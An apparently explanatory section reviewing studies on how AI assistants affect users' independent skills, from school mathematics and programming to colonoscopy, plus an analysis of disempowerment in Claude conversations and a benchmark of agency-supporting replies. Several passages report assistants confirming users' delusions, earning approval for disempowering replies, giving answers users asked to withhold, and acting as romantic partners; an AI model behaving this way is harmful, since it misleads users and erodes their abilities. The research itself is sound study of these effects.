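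## What studies of AI users show about dependence and skill

In the repairs example, a person who relied on the delegating assistant lost half of what they could do alone, but that figure was illustrative. Researchers have measured such losses by giving people an AI assistant for minutes or months, then taking it away and testing them. People usually did better with the assistant. After it was removed, those who had received finished answers tended to do worse than people who had worked alone throughout, while those who had received hints or explanations mostly did about as well.

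The studies show how large the gap can be between what people can do with and without an assistant. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would need a model of the human that predicts this gap. The studies can't show whether that objective would make people dependent, because none of the assistants in them was trained on it.

### Taking the assistant away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied the use of AI in school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

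Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken alone. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did no better or worse on the test than students who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both assistants were teaching mathematics. The study's main weakness is that all the students came from one school and used the assistants for only a few hours.

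Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found both effects after a single session of 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and randomly gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which people could skip without penalty.

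| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not those who had copied the assistant's answers. When they repeated the experiment, they instead excluded people based on a test taken before the help began. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

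If each problem were a goal and people had the average chance of solving it, the gaps in the second and third experiments would equal 0.23 and 0.46 bits of goal-attainment power (with ζ at 2). These are smaller than the 1 bit lost in the repairs example, but they followed just 15 minutes of use. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade within hours or grow with daily use. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, and people with more at stake might have tried harder once the help was gone.

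Skipping a problem doesn't lower a person's empowerment, but a designer has to decide how long the modelled person keeps trying in order to calculate their goal-attainment power. Giving up accounted for only part of the drop in performance in the reading experiment, where people who had used AI solved 83% of the questions they attempted, compared with 90% for those who hadn't.

The participants in these experiments had little reason to care about fractions. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library, which was closer to their work. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

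The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They weren't reliably faster, although all of them finished the second task and four of the 26 without AI did not. So using AI can reduce skill without greatly improving performance. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

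This study was small, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the quiz measured what they had learned in half an hour. The assistant was also less capable than the ones programmers use now. Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be larger with agents that write code on their own, because some participants seemed to learn by working out what to ask.

### Answers, hints and explanations

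Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
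| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The groups are very small. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning. Still, comparing the first and fourth groups shows why records of accepted code are a poor measure of skill. Both let the assistant write the program, and they differed mainly in whether they asked about it afterwards.

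Liu and colleagues saw a similar split when they repeated the fractions experiment. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation, but these participants too had chosen how to use the assistant. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence because it compared different assistants.

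Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people gave up for help. They analysed data from 124 people who put six objects in order according to five rules. For part of the experiment, two of the three groups could learn the correct position of one object by giving up either 0.1 or 0.18 points, where solving the puzzle earned one point. People in the 0.1-point group asked for help about twice as often as those in the 0.18-point group.

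Everyone then worked alone. Compared with the start, the group that never had help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute, the group with expensive help 1.66 more and the group with cheap help 1.32 more. This order fits the idea that easy help displaces practice, but the differences could be due to chance. The three groups were about equally accurate, so the group with cheap help had mainly gained less speed than the others.

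Wu and colleagues found that the share of time a person had worked before asking predicted how much the person improved. After they controlled for this share and for initial ability, the number of requests did not predict improvement. An assistant that only counted requests would therefore miss the difference between someone who asks after five minutes of thought and someone who asks at once.

In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues used people's speed while help was available to predict their speed alone. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute, or about 6% of their actual unassisted speed, for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. A model of people's abilities learned from records of assisted work would make the same mistake and overrate those who relied on the assistant.

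Some kinds of help have left people more capable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a study of call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant. During outages, they still handled chats faster than they did before they had it. This is good evidence that skill can outlast the help, though workers also gain experience over time. In another study, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao points out that the computer replaced the opponent, so the player still had to find the moves.

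Yao also reports a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) with practising patent lawyers, in which AI improved the quality of their drafting. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but their work was more often either poor or good. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. A model of the human that assumed the average effect for every junior lawyer would be wrong about both groups.

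Yao's own study suggests that the two groups may be hard to tell apart from records of practice. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not observe who used AI, and so looked for a pattern that AI use might leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT came out, users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain.

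The relationship was weaker, and could have been chance, among users who were also on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI. At one contest, newer entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern were even on higher-scoring teams, though this result was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise but exclude those who have it solve the practice problems for them. The data fit that explanation but can't establish it, since solving problems at the first attempt may also mean that someone is improving.

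### Months of use in colonoscopy

Doctors performing colonoscopies can use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after they began using it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

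This is the most worrying result, because the skill protects patients and the doctors already had it. It is also less certain than the results of the randomised experiments, because the procedures were not assigned at random. The patients examined without AI before its introduction may have differed from those examined without it afterwards, and the season or other changes at the centres may have affected the result.

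*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
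| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed reliably from its starting level. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors, because those who had found growths least often at the start did few of the procedures in the last phase.

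The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their procedures when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work without AI again. The experienced Norwegian doctors may instead never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't improve their results.

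The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, and for the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases. If they would otherwise have improved in that time, their lack of improvement was itself a form of dependence.

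### What conversations and benchmarks can reveal

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

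This definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. A user who acts on a conspiracy theory that the assistant confirmed counts as disempowered, but may have as many options as before, like the visitor who trusts the labels on rewired buttons.

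Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had language models rate each conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales, for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The rating for distorted beliefs was severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion. It was severe for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the assistant, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

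Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users asked the assistant to write messages to a partner and appeared to send them word for word.

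Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since a user who regrets a message may never come back to say so. The rates come from one company's assistant, and analyzing each conversation separately can't detect a skill that fades over months.

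In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that the harm had reached the user's value judgements or actions. An assistant trained to win approval could therefore learn to do things that people would object to if they recognised them.

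Despite that risk, ordinary training may not strongly reward such behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that predicts human preferences, of the kind developers use in training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies this model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. In conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant, its users or the users who left ratings had changed.

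*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the assistants' behaviour instead, using 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Another language model marks the replies. An updated version covers 25 models, all now more than a year old.

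In the test of encouraging learning, a simulated user asks for guidance on a question but doesn't want to be told the answer, and a reply that reveals it loses seven of the ten points. Assistants scored 33.5% on average, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 62%. They typically explained the method and then gave the answer anyway. So even when the user had asked for a tutor, they behaved more like the ordinary ChatGPT in the Turkish school than like the tutor there.

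Newer models did better on some behaviours and worse on others. Four of the newest scored 62% to 81% on asking for missing information, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But scores for keeping social boundaries, such as declining to act as someone's romantic partner, fell from about 90% or more for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting a user's unusual values.

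Whether a reply supports a person's agency is partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people rated a sample of replies, their agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmark also covers only single replies to simulated users, so it can't measure changes in a real person's abilities. The Turkish tutor would probably have scored well for encouraging learning, yet its students only matched those who had practised without AI. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers against training their models to raise these scores.

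### Testing people without the assistant

A company usually knows how often people accept its assistant's suggestions, how satisfied they are and how often they succeed with its help. None of these figures can by itself distinguish empowerment from dependence, because an assistant that does the work for people and one that coaches them could both score well. Ellis and colleagues' study of programmers, for instance, measured acceptance and preference but not what people could write alone afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that usage data cover many people but don't show whether they are gaining skills, while controlled studies show this only on a small scale.

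Asking people what they learned may help a little. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers without AI reported learning more, which matched the quiz results, and both groups said they enjoyed the task. But self-reports are unlikely to show how large a loss is, and someone who never works without AI has little chance to find out.

A test without the assistant can show a loss of skill if there is something to compare the results with. Testing the same people before and after is not enough if they would have improved anyway, as the Norwegian study illustrates. A group that never had the assistant shows what people could have done without it. Timing also matters. A test on the day the assistant is removed measures how ready people are for a sudden breakdown, while a test some weeks later measures how much they recover.

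People also have to take the test without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. A company could avoid some of this difficulty by studying outages, as the call-centre researchers did, or by having the assistant give only hints during short, randomly chosen periods. Hints still help, so the second method would give only an upper estimate of what people can do alone.

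These tests can also check an assistant's model of the human. Researchers could record the model's predictions of how well each person will do alone, then remove the assistant and compare the predictions with the results. They should check the errors separately for beginners and experts, since a model could be right on average while overestimating half of the junior lawyers and underestimating the rest. The results can't establish which skills are worth keeping, and many people would willingly give up some, such as navigating by the stars. But a designer who wants an assistant to plan for times when it is unavailable needs to know what people can do without it, which records of assisted work don't show.
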